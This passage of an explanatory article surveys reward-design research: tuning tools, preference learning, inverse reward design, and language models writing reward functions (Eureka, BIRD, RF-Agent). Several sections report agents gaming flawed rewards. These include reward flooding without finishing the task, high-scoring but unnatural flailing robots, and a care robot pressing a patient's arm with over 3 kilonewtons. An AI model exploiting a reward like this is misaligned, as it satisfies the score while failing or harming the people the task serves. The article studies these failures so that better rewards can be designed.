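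Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online. Thirty set the weights for a route across a grid with several types of terrain, and 60 set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep clear of a person's head and body, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. Designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average. It also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the gap between the true reward the robot earned and the most it could have earned.

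Three further experiments, with 80 people each, varied the difficulty, the number of factors in each environment and the number of environments. Across these, the method reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%. These figures are probably a better guide to what a designer could expect. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the method no longer saved a statistically significant amount of time, though regret still fell.

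The participants also had an easier job than a real designer. Ratner and colleagues showed them the path the robot should take, so they only had to find weights that reproduced it and didn't have to decide how close the robot could come to a person's head.

The most informative experiment about interactions varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each environment. The method worked best with three or four. With all five, it did no better than ordinary design, because the designer again had to balance every terrain at once. The method therefore helps most when each environment omits some factors, but such an environment can't show how the omitted factors interact with the rest.

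The method could expose an interaction if someone compared the separate rewards before the program combined them. Suppose the hospital robot's post round requires waking a patient to count more than twice as much as a late delivery, while its blood round requires it to count less than half as much. No single ratio satisfies both, which shows that the importance of lateness depends on the cargo. But the program is built on the assumption that one set of true weights exists, so it will produce a compromise that may be wrong for both rounds. As Ratner and colleagues use it, the method speeds up tuning but hides this kind of conflict.

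### Looking for revealing test cases

The tool by He and Anca Dragan, which looks for environments where a reward fails, keeps a range of plausible true weights, as Ratner's program does. It proposes the environment where the designer's next reward should tell it most:

information gained = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the answer

Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. On an empty road, both sets make the car drive the same way, so the designer's answer provides no information about which is right. If the tool instead proposes a road where one set makes the car overtake and the other makes it slow down, the answer identifies the right set and provides the full bit. The designer revises the reward for the proposed road, and the tool searches for the next one.

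He and Dragan tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own university. The experts designed a reward for getting a simulated car into the left-hand lane past other cars and obstacles. The reward was a weighted sum of six factors, such as speed, steering effort and distance from other cars, and each expert revised it over four rounds. In different trials, the new roads came from the tool, from a list of the most crowded roads or from a random draw. The experts could watch the car but didn't have the true weights, so He and Dragan judged the results by counting seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping.

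The rewards that experts wrote using the tool's roads caused the fewest violations on average. The tool often chose roads that a person would not have chosen, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the car crashed. The crowded roads looked harder, but the designers learned less from them because they tended to repeat problems that earlier revisions had already fixed. In several of the tool's most revealing cases, the car broke none of the seven rules. In some of these, it narrowly missed another car, which the experts disliked but a simple checklist would not have flagged.

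This tool can reveal an interaction between factors. If the delivery robot's reward is a weighted sum of charge and distance, different plausible weights will produce different behavior when the robot is far from the charger with a low battery, so the tool may propose that case. The designer will then find that any weights that bring the robot home also keep it away from the parcels when its battery is full, which strongly suggests that the reward needs another term. In He and Dragan's method, the designer can add a factor at any stage, and the tool reprocesses all the earlier answers with the new factor included.

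The tool is much less useful for interactions with a factor that isn't in the reward. A heavy load doubles the robot's power consumption, but if the reward leaves out load, every candidate reward scores a route the same whether the robot is loaded or empty. All the candidates share this error, so a heavy load doesn't reveal any difference between them, and the tool will propose one only by chance. The tool also needs a simulator that can produce the cases that expose mistakes, and it has to plan a route for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. He and Dragan tested it with fast planning algorithms and regard combining it efficiently with reinforcement learning as an open problem.

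### Scoring a reward before training

The remaining tool removes training from the loop altogether. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask someone who knows the task to rank some recorded trajectories. A computer ranks the same trajectories by their return under the proposed reward, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the same Kendall's tau-b that Booth and colleagues used:

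coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so a designer who relies on it has less opportunity to overfit. Adding a potential-based shaping reward doesn't change the result either, if the trajectories have the same starting conditions and the task never ends.

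In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car's return is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above staying parked. Most people would reverse those two and agree with the rest of the ranking. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient gives every pair the same importance, so this reward gets a fairly high score even though a car following it would accept a 10% chance of crashing rather than stay parked. The designer also needs to see which pairs are wrong.

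In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners compared rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. In each round they saw two ready-made rewards, many of them from the study by Booth and colleagues, and picked the one they thought better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. With the rewards alone, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. They also rated the work as less demanding when they had the coefficient, at about 2 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.2. They finished faster with it on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison left out the time needed to rank the trajectories.

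The "expert" in this study was the task metric. Participants could see from the coefficient how well each reward agreed with the right answer, so it is not surprising that the coefficient helped. They also only had to choose between two finished rewards.

A second study was closer to real design work. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight weights of the reward for *Lunar Lander*, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All of them could see the return that their current weights gave each landing, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

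Agents trained on the final weights from participants who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five participants who didn't see it. The difference was barely statistically significant, and with such small groups, a couple of unusually good or bad rewards could have changed either figure substantially. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The weights supplied with *Lunar Lander* succeed every time, so good weights for these eight factors exist, but most participants didn't find them.

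Muslimani and colleagues assume that the eight factors are enough to express what the expert wants, so in this study the coefficient only helped with tuning. It could also reveal an interaction between factors. For example, no weighted sum can get both of the comparisons of battery and distance right. Any weights that get one right get the other wrong, so the coefficient stays at (1 − 1)/2 = 0 however the designer changes them. If the coefficient won't rise whatever the weights, that suggests the formula has the wrong form.

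The designer needs many comparisons for this to work. By Cover's theorem, a weighted sum with eight adjustable weights can usually match about 60% of all possible sets of answers to 15 comparisons, so it would often fit answers chosen by coin toss. A perfect score on 15 pairs is therefore weak evidence that a weighted sum is right. A weighted sum would almost never fit random answers to all 148 pairs.

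## Learning the trade-offs from people's judgements

A nurse may not be able to say how many woken patients an urgent blood sample is worth, but may see straight away which of two recorded delivery rounds went better. People who argue that nobody can write such trade-offs by hand usually recommend using these judgements instead. They would show people examples of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and have a computer find a reward that fits the answers. Researchers call this method preference learning and the resulting reward a reward model. Muslimani and colleagues used similar judgements to check rewards that people had written.

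### From a choice to a reward

The usual method has five steps:

1. The computer shows a person two clips of behaviour, A and B, usually of equal length.
2. The person picks the better one or, in some versions, calls them equal.
3. The reward model gives a reward to every step of each clip and adds them up, which produces two totals, G(A) and G(B).
4. A formula converts the totals into the probability that a person would pick A.
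5. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices more probable.

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's total is 1 point higher, A has a 73% chance, and if it is 3 points higher, A has a 95% chance.

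Suppose two clips of the delivery robot both start 100 metres from the charger with 15% battery. In clip A, the robot turns back to recharge. In clip B, it drives on towards some parcels and stops 200 metres from the charger with 5% left, enough for only 50 metres. An untrained reward model gives A a total reward of 1 and B a total of 2, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e), or 27%, but the person picks A.

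Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which for each comparison is −ln P(the clip the person picked). Here the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. It falls fastest if A's total rises and B's falls, each in proportion to 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. If each total moved by exactly 0.73, they would become 1.73 and 1.27. The predicted chance of picking A would rise to 61%, and the loss would fall to 0.49. In practice, training changes the numbers inside the model that produce the totals, so one answer also affects the scores of similar situations.

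The computer infers the sizes of the rewards from how consistently people choose, so it may not be able to work them out when people are perfectly consistent. In their study of human preference models, Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can play safe and earn 0, or gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. People who always pick the better outcome will prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth 11. In the same way, choices between a delivery, standing still and a flat battery don't show how many deliveries make up for one flat battery. To learn that, the computer needs people to compare longer clips, such as one with 20 deliveries and a flat battery and one with neither.

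### Learning an interaction that nobody wrote

If the reward model is a weighted sum, comparisons can only find its weights, as the questions proposed by Shi and Knox do. A neural network can also learn how the factors combine. Many networks consist of units that each calculate

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c)

where the x's are inputs and training sets the w's and c. The shortfall term for the delivery robot, max(0, 0.1d + 5 − b), is exactly one such unit, with weights of 0.1 on distance and −1 on charge. If the robot's load is a third input, two units can represent both rates of power consumption. Nobody has to write either rule, because the right choices between clips will push the network towards them.

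But the clips people compare have to show the robot both near its charger and far from it, at both high and low charge. If the robot has 80% charge in every clip, people will prefer it near the parcels, and a network that has learned "farther from the charger is better" will fit their answers perfectly. If it has 15% charge in every clip, the network will learn the opposite.

Ordinary recordings may not include the combinations of factors the network needs. If every clip comes from the robot's first trip out with a full battery, the charge at d metres from the charger is always 100 − 0.1d percent, so it is 80% whenever the robot is 200 metres out. The network then can't separate the effect of charge on people's judgements from the effect of distance, and no clip shows a robot with 15% charge beside its charger. A network doesn't need an example of every combination if most of the interactions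 are absent or simple, but a designer can't be sure in advance which examples can be left out.

*Masked IRL* (2025) reports that reward models for robots that learn from demonstrations often pick up accidental correlations of this kind. Its method uses a language model to work out from a person's instructions which parts of the situation are irrelevant. Training then penalises the reward model if those parts affect its output.

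A designer can also restrict the reward model to a chosen list of terms, but then it can't learn any interaction that isn't on the list. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) presents a method that infers one agent's reward so that another agent can influence the first. The method still beat a baseline without that influence after researchers added two or five interaction terms that the true reward didn't contain. It may therefore be reasonable to include a few unnecessary interactions to avoid leaving out one that matters.

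### Asking about the context

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, try to learn interactions from fewer answers by asking about them directly. In one of their examples, a robot arm works near a stove, and its distance from the stove matters a great deal when the stove is hot but not when it is off. They argue that the person's preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases, and that only the importance of the distance has changed. Their method therefore learns the preference separately from the importance of the distance.

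The person first judges one factor at a time. They see two situations and say in which one the robot respects that factor better, or that there is no difference. For distance from a laptop, an empty mug farther away is better than a full mug beside it. For distance from a stove that is off, all positions are equally good. The computer trains a small neural network on these answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula, to produce a calibrated feature, a version of the factor that takes the rest of the situation into account. The person then compares whole situations, and the computer fits a weight to each calibrated feature.

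The final reward is still a weighted sum, but its factors contain learned interactions. For the delivery robot, people could be asked about how well it stays within reach of the charger. At 200 metres from the charger, a robot with 80% charge does this better than one with 15%. With 80% charge, 20 metres and 200 metres are equally acceptable. The person answering doesn't need to know that the robot uses 0.1% of its charge per metre.

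In tests with simulated users, a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The new method and the alternatives each started with 100 training questions if context affected one factor, or 300 if it affected all three. They then learned new rewards from further comparisons. The calibrated features needed a tenth as many of these comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and were up to 15% more accurate with only 5 to 10 comparisons. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three factors.

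These tests suited the method. The simulated users' preferences were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes, and each feature depended on only one aspect of the context. The method failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The training questions used random pairs of situations, and a randomly chosen stove temperature is almost never exactly zero.

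Twelve people then taught the robot how far a utensil should stay from a person and from a stove, answering 100 questions about each. They rated the learned features as closer to their own preferences than the plain distances were, even after only 25 answers. Ratings improved with 50 answers and then levelled off. People could therefore teach an interaction in a fairly short session, although they judged the learned features only by inspecting them on a screen.

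Their preferences also differed. For distance from a person, six of the 12 wanted roughly the same pattern, while the other six described five different ones. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. A designer who writes one interaction for everyone would get it wrong for many of them, and so would a model trained on everyone's answers together. Pooling pairwise choices also hides which tastes tend to go together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that choices between two options can't reveal this, but choosing the best of three can.

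### A written reward as evidence

A computer can also learn from a reward that someone has already written. Inverse reward design treats that reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the main example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot drives to a target across dirt and grass. Its designer writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass, but doesn't anticipate lava. The reward therefore has no penalty for lava, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into it.

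Alice had places without lava in mind when she wrote her reward, so it is equally consistent with a true reward that has a huge penalty for lava and one that has no penalty. The robot is therefore uncertain about the true reward for crossing lava.

That knowledge helps only if the robot is cautious. Suppose a shortcut across the lava saves 5 points, and crossing the lava could be worth −20, 0 or +20 with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that plans by the average will take the shortcut. The robot in the paper plans for the worst plausible reward, −20, so it goes around the lava.

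In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. In a harder test, it had no label for lava and received only 50 sensor readings for each patch of ground, but it still avoided most of the lava. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had to label every patch as dirt, grass or target. The written rewards were artificial, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles real designers' mistakes.

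Inverse reward design partly addresses the problem of unforeseen factors, because the robot can avoid lava that nobody listed. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

The method helps less with unforeseen interactions, because it considers only weighted sums. Suppose the delivery robot's designer tests it near the charger with a low battery and far away with a full one. These tests may leave little doubt about the weight of either factor. All the plausible weighted sums will then give similar scores when the robot is far away with a low battery, so it will have little uncertainty to make it cautious.

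Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected later systems to use the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. The tools by Ratner and by He and Dragan developed this idea. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) continues the work of correcting written rewards with people's feedback.

### Factors the model can't see

People comparing clips can react to factors that nobody listed. If they see the hospital robot's headlamp wake a patient, they will prefer the other clip, even if the designer never thought about headlamps. But the reward model can learn this only if its inputs include the lamp. Otherwise, the choice will have the same effect as a labelling error, or the model will link it to something else in the clip.

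Katz and colleagues found this limit in their driving study. The network they added to the hand-written reward received the distance between two cars but not which car was in front. For one driver, it learned to value being ahead of the other car and being behind it equally. When they added an input based on the gap along the road and the difference in speed, the network learned that this driver preferred to be in front, a preference the driver's answers had already contained.

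Learning from people's judgements solves much of the problem of specifying how factors interact, since nobody has to write the interactions down. The problem of listing the factors mostly becomes one of choosing what the model can observe and which situations people will compare. Using a camera avoids the need for a list, but silent video can't show that a motor is noisy.

People can also name missing factors in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches a robot's planned movement and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds distance from the laptop to the list of factors, widens that factor to cover other electronics, and removes factors that don't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

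The researchers tested this in seven simulated navigation tasks, some with lava. Their system scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is the best possible result, while an earlier method that could only add factors scored between 0.59 and 1. Twelve people who tried both also thought the new system understood their intentions better. However, these participants had an advantage over most designers, because the screen showed them the correct movement beside the robot's.

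The system can find a factor the designer missed, but only after someone has seen the robot do something wrong. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which is less useful for unusual personal preferences. And because the reward is a weighted sum, adding the right factor doesn't capture how it interacts with the others.

### What a choice expresses

The person picked clip A because they could see that the delivery robot in clip B would run flat, though it hadn't yet. If the true reward counts only delivered parcels, both clips earn 0, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the person is equally likely to pick either. A reward model can explain the person's choice only by giving a higher reward for being near the charger. It has then learned a real interaction between battery and distance, but it rewards being near the charger for its own sake and may keep the robot parked.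 Marklund and colleagues prove that comparisons of single moves can make a reward model learn value instead of reward.

Knox and colleagues propose changing the formula to account for these expectations. They replace each clip's total with its regret, the amount of future return the agent has thrown away:

regret = V(start) − (G + V(end))

V is the value of a situation if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and G is the reward earned in the clip. Suppose the starting situation is worth 3 points. Clip A earns nothing but ends in a situation still worth 3, so its regret is 0. Clip B earns nothing and leaves the robot stranded in a situation worth 0, so its regret is 3. From this difference in regret, the formula gives A a 95% chance of being preferred, without any added reward for being near the charger.

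They tested this with 50 people who had learned to steer a simulated delivery van. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. Over 1,812 choices between short clips, the regret formula gave the option people picked an average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the usual formula and 50% for guessing (geometric averages calculated from the reported losses). The improvement is small because the choices were hard to predict under either formula.

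The regret formula led to a near-perfect policy more often than the other formula when there were roughly 18 to 90 choices to learn from, but both always did with about 180 or more. The wrong model of people's choices therefore isn't always harmful, at least in a small task where the reward is a weighted sum of known factors. Regret is also harder to compute, because the computer has to estimate the best possible behaviour under each reward it considers.

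Comparing clips of equal length also can't show whether the learned reward is off by a constant amount per step. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the predicted choices don't change. But if an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, the addition turns that loss into a gain of 1 point per step, and the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever.

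The wording of the questions also affects what people express. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues told people which factor the robot was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, this made the questions easier to answer and the learned rewards more accurate after ten answers. But in simulations with only one uncertain factor, the benefit peaked early and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that factor against the others. One participant in the study was also unsure how much priority to give the factor they were asked to focus on. Although questions about one factor at a time are easier, people eventually have to judge the trade-off between factors too.

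### Accurate on the data, wrong after training

A reward model can predict nearly all of people's choices and still produce a bad policy, because training pushes the agent towards behaviour that the model scores too highly. Researchers call this an error–regret mismatch, where regret is the return lost by following the resulting policy instead of the best one.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right in 9,999 of 10,000 recorded situations. In the remaining one, a heavily loaded robot is far from its charger, and the model's reward is 10 points too high. The average squared error is only 100/10,000 = 0.01. But if that reward is the highest available, a robot trained to maximize the model's reward will get into that situation as often as it can, and the model will be wrong by 10 points each time.

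*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses this effect for reward models learned from people's feedback. The basic relationship is

error under the new policy ≤ √C × √(average squared error on the training data)

C measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the training data. To calculate it, we divide how often the policy visits each situation by how often that situation appears in the data, square the ratio, and average the squares over the data. If the robot spends all its time in the situation that appeared once in 10,000, C is 10,000. The limit is then 100 × 0.1 = 10 points, which equals the error in the example. To guarantee an error of no more than 1 point in this case, the average squared error would have to be 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. A low enough average squared error therefore guarantees a good result, but how low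 it must be depends on the rarest situation the policy might seek out.

*Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared people's judgements of real robots with the output of three reward models for robots that learn from video. For picking up and placing objects, the models put 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as people did. For using tools, the figure was only 52% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, but the models' rewards kept rising as the lid approached the table.

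The models had learned to recognise progress, but not how a collision should affect the value of that progress. Tian and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples of failure, since robot datasets consist mostly of successes. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-5, one of the three models, but a more capable model would still need to know which failures people mind. Showing videos of real failures to GPT-5 brought its judgements closer to people's.

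Standard tests can miss the problem because they measure accuracy on fixed comparisons. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's test accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for language models' reward models, reports that its scores are a good guide to which reward model will pick the best of several finished answers. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that scores on the same test were negatively correlated with how much language models improved in training. Accuracy on examples similar to the training prompts was a better guide. Training can move a model much further from its usual behaviour than picking from a few answers can.

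*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by the true reward earned by a policy trained on it. This is a better test in theory, but the true reward is known only in simulation. Elsewhere, people have to judge the policy's new behaviour.

Designers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it during training, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the policy's current behaviour. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. But the method reuses old comparisons, so it can't show what people prefer when a loaded robot is far from its charger if nobody has compared such clips. Someone would have to watch the newly trained robot and make new comparisons.

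## Having a language model write the reward

Language models can also write the reward function itself. A designer describes the task in ordinary language, and the model returns a short Python program that gives a number for each step. Software then runs the trial-and-error loop that people used to run by hand:

1. The language model writes several candidate rewards from the task description and, usually, the simulator's source code.
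2. The computer checks that each candidate runs. Some methods also check that it ranks recorded successes above recorded failures.
3. A learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each candidate that passes.
4. The computer scores each policy on the task.
5. It keeps the best reward and sends the language model a report on how training went. The model revises that reward, and the loop starts again.

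*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of this loop in a simulation where a robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and all passed the checks. After a million steps of training on each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. The software kept the best reward and gave the model a record of how that reward's terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training. The model then wrote a new version.

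The gap between 0% and 89% depends partly on the learning algorithm. The researchers behind the BIRD benchmark deliberately used a modest one, because a stronger algorithm solves several of these tasks with almost any reasonable reward. But luck in writing the reward can matter far more than luck in training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied a grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It estimated that 96% of the variation in success came from which reward the language model happened to write, with a plausible range of 66% to 100%.

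Language models also make the mistake that Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, where bonuses for helpful steps add up until the agent earns a high reward without finishing the task, as the delivery robot did on its charger. In a task with a gap in a wall of lava, agents trained on the model's first reward design succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% for agents that received only the sparse reward.

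Showing the model its results, with warnings about common mistakes, seemed to help a lot. In the key-and-door task, success reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% for the sparse reward alone. But when the first prompt included the same warnings, revising the reward no longer had a reliable advantage. Much of the gain probably came from people telling the model what to avoid.

### Comparison with rewards written by experts

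*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work by using GPT-4 to write reward functions. For each task, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions a round for five rounds, and Ma, Liang and colleagues repeated the whole search five times. They compared the results with rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, using 29 simulated tasks and 10 kinds of robot. They report that Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

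The 83% appears to include ties, since it matches the 24 tasks on which Eureka did at least as well as the experts. Eureka had up to 400 attempts at each task and could check the score after each attempt. The experts' rewards had an advantage too, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. The result shows that a large search can beat experts' published rewards, but not that it would beat an expert who also had 400 attempts.

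When Eureka started from the experts' rewards, it improved on them, even when those rewards were poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward from them. Dawes reached much the same conclusion about human judgement in 1979. This supports the second half of the argument against hand design more than the first. Still, choosing variables is easier in a simulator than in a hospital, because the simulator's code lists the available ones by name.

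### Mostly weighted sums

A Python program can express any interaction, so one might expect language models to write rewards full of them. They mostly don't. One of Eureka's rewards, for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target position, ends with

R = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin penalty

where closeness depends on the gap between the object and the nearest fingertip. Earlier versions had simply added rotation and closeness. The model changed the shape of the curves, added a term and set new weights, but the result is still a weighted sum.

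The spin penalty is also backwards. It is zero up to a speed of 0.5, and above that it equals exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)). The penalty is almost 1 just over the threshold but only 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so it barely penalizes very fast spinning. Eureka selects rewards by how well the trained policy scores, so a term that does the opposite of what its name suggests can remain if the score is good.

The BIRD researchers report that most generated rewards are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. They think this is why each extra round brings a smaller gain. They also measured the distance between the generated rewards and the hand-written ones supplied with the tasks, which the model wasn't shown. Their measure ignores potential-based shaping. The distance is 0 for two rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones.

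On ten robot-arm tasks, the best rewards from three of the methods were at a distance of about 0.2 from the hand-written ones, and further rounds didn't bring them closer. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance clearly fell in one and rose in ten. A smaller distance didn't predict a better score. The comparison covers only the kinds of situation that a successful policy visits, so it could easily miss a difference in how two rewards treat a robot far from its charger with a low battery.

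Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a driving game. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, they asked a language model to write rewards as weighted sums. When they adjusted the weights of all the rewards to match one of the best, the rewards became almost perfectly correlated with it, so the model had been writing much the same terms each time with different weights. They suggest that better tuning of the weights might make the results more consistent.

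A search that can choose between sums and products may also end up with sums. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to combine factors people had supplied, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For household tasks in a text-based simulation, the factors were success and the average quality of the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of each attempt. Early in one search, many of the formulas were products with no limit on their size. Over nine rounds, sums and other more stable forms largely replaced them.

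Cheng and colleagues explain that one factor near zero makes the whole product near zero, which makes training unstable. Sometimes a designer wants this effect, since a delivery robot that strands itself arguably should get no reward for driving quietly. But if an untrained robot strands itself on every trip, the product is always zero, and the robot can't learn that driving quietly is better. The formula that best expresses a preference may therefore be hard to learn from, and an automated search that judges formulas by their results will tend to drop it.

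On types of household task that the agents hadn't trained on, changing how the four factors were combined raised the success rate from 30.5% with equal weights to 65% with the formula that the search found. When the researchers reversed the sign of a factor in a separate mathematics experiment, the search corrected the error by giving that factor a negative weight. However, the search could only use factors that people had written.

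### Searching over structure as well as weights

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to get language models to make larger changes. Eureka builds on one winner per round, which can leave it stuck with a mediocre design. RF-Agent keeps every reward it has tried in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. It decides which branch to continue by weighing the branch's best results against how little it has explored that branch, and adds the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is.

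It then asks the model to add or remove a term, adjust only the weights, borrow terms from other successful rewards, reason about the revisions that led to the current reward, or write a deliberately different one. Replacing any one of these requests with a generic one made the results worse.

The table shows average scores on seven tasks when GPT-4o wrote the rewards. A score of 0 matches the result of training directly on the task metric, and a score of 1 matches the result of using the experts' reward. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

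| Method | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| REvolve | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The expert's reward barely worked on the cabinet, so any method that made progress there got an enormous relative score. Without it, automated search still wins, but by 11% to 34% rather than by a factor of two or more. (REvolve keeps a population of rewards and breeds new ones from them.)

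To compare such methods under equal conditions, BIRD implemented 14 published methods in one system and ran six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. The same language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards, and each search trained 40 policies, except for one method that trained four. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the others was consistently better than the rest, and RF-Agent's previously reported lead over REvolve did not reappear. RF-Agent's own paper tried at least 80 rewards per search, so the smaller searches in BIRD may have held it back.

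They also tested 30 individual design choices, many of them from published methods. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where its own reward was highest;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- judging candidates by success at the task;
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation.

Feedback on each term of the reward was not among the four, although removing it had lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6% in the original experiments. Much of the advice on improving these systems may therefore apply only to the tasks where someone first tried it. The same is true of many hand-tuned rewards.

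The researchers then built two recipes by starting from an existing method, trying 24 variations on four tasks and adding five simple choices. The first, ERA-U, ranks candidates using a vision model's assessment of the robot's behaviour. The second, ERA-S, differs only in ranking them by a score supplied with the task. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, and the order was the same when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development.

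On three of the four groups of tasks, the score that guided ERA-S was a hand-written reward. The language model didn't have access to the formula, but the search depended on it. In those cases, automation moved the hand-written trade-offs from the reward the robot learns from to the reward used to judge the result.

### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 video clips to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. Without knowing which method had produced each clip, they rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. Two raters who both worked on the project are a small, unrepresentative panel, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion.

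Some of the results were clear despite the small panel of raters. Of 67 policies for a humanoid robot that had to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the maximum score under the hand-written reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the robots flailed their limbs frantically. Two simple control programs that the researchers wrote, one that made the robot hop facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, scored about as well.

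The reference reward for these tasks multiplies terms for posture, speed and gentle effort rather than taking a weighted sum, so a good score on one can't make up for a very bad score on another. It still fails because it doesn't describe how people walk or crawl, which is the problem in the first half of the argument. The second half is about interactions, which this reward includes. Success that looked unnatural was less common in the other tasks. Across all the tasks, raters thought the robot had largely done what it was told in 75 clips, 11 of which looked unnatural.

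The most alarming case was a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reward did include terms for contact force, as well as distance, direction and speed. But it is summed over an episode of 1,000 steps, so a brief, dangerous push may lower the total only slightly, even though a person would care about the worst moment.

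Searching through more candidate rewards doesn't fix a bad score. Suppose engineers score rewards for the hospital robot by the share of samples that arrive on time. One reward produces a quiet robot that delivers 95% on time, and another produces a loud one that delivers 97%. The software keeps the loud one. With 40 candidates instead of two, it has more chances to find a policy that gives up quiet for a slightly better score, as we would expect from the theorem about omitted attributes.

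### Using a vision model as the judge

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the success score with assessments from a vision model, a language model that can also interpret images. The system, RDA, first splits the designer's instruction into smaller tasks. After each round of training, the vision model uses images of the robot to rate each task from 0 to 1 and explain what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the best average rating and uses the explanations to revise it.

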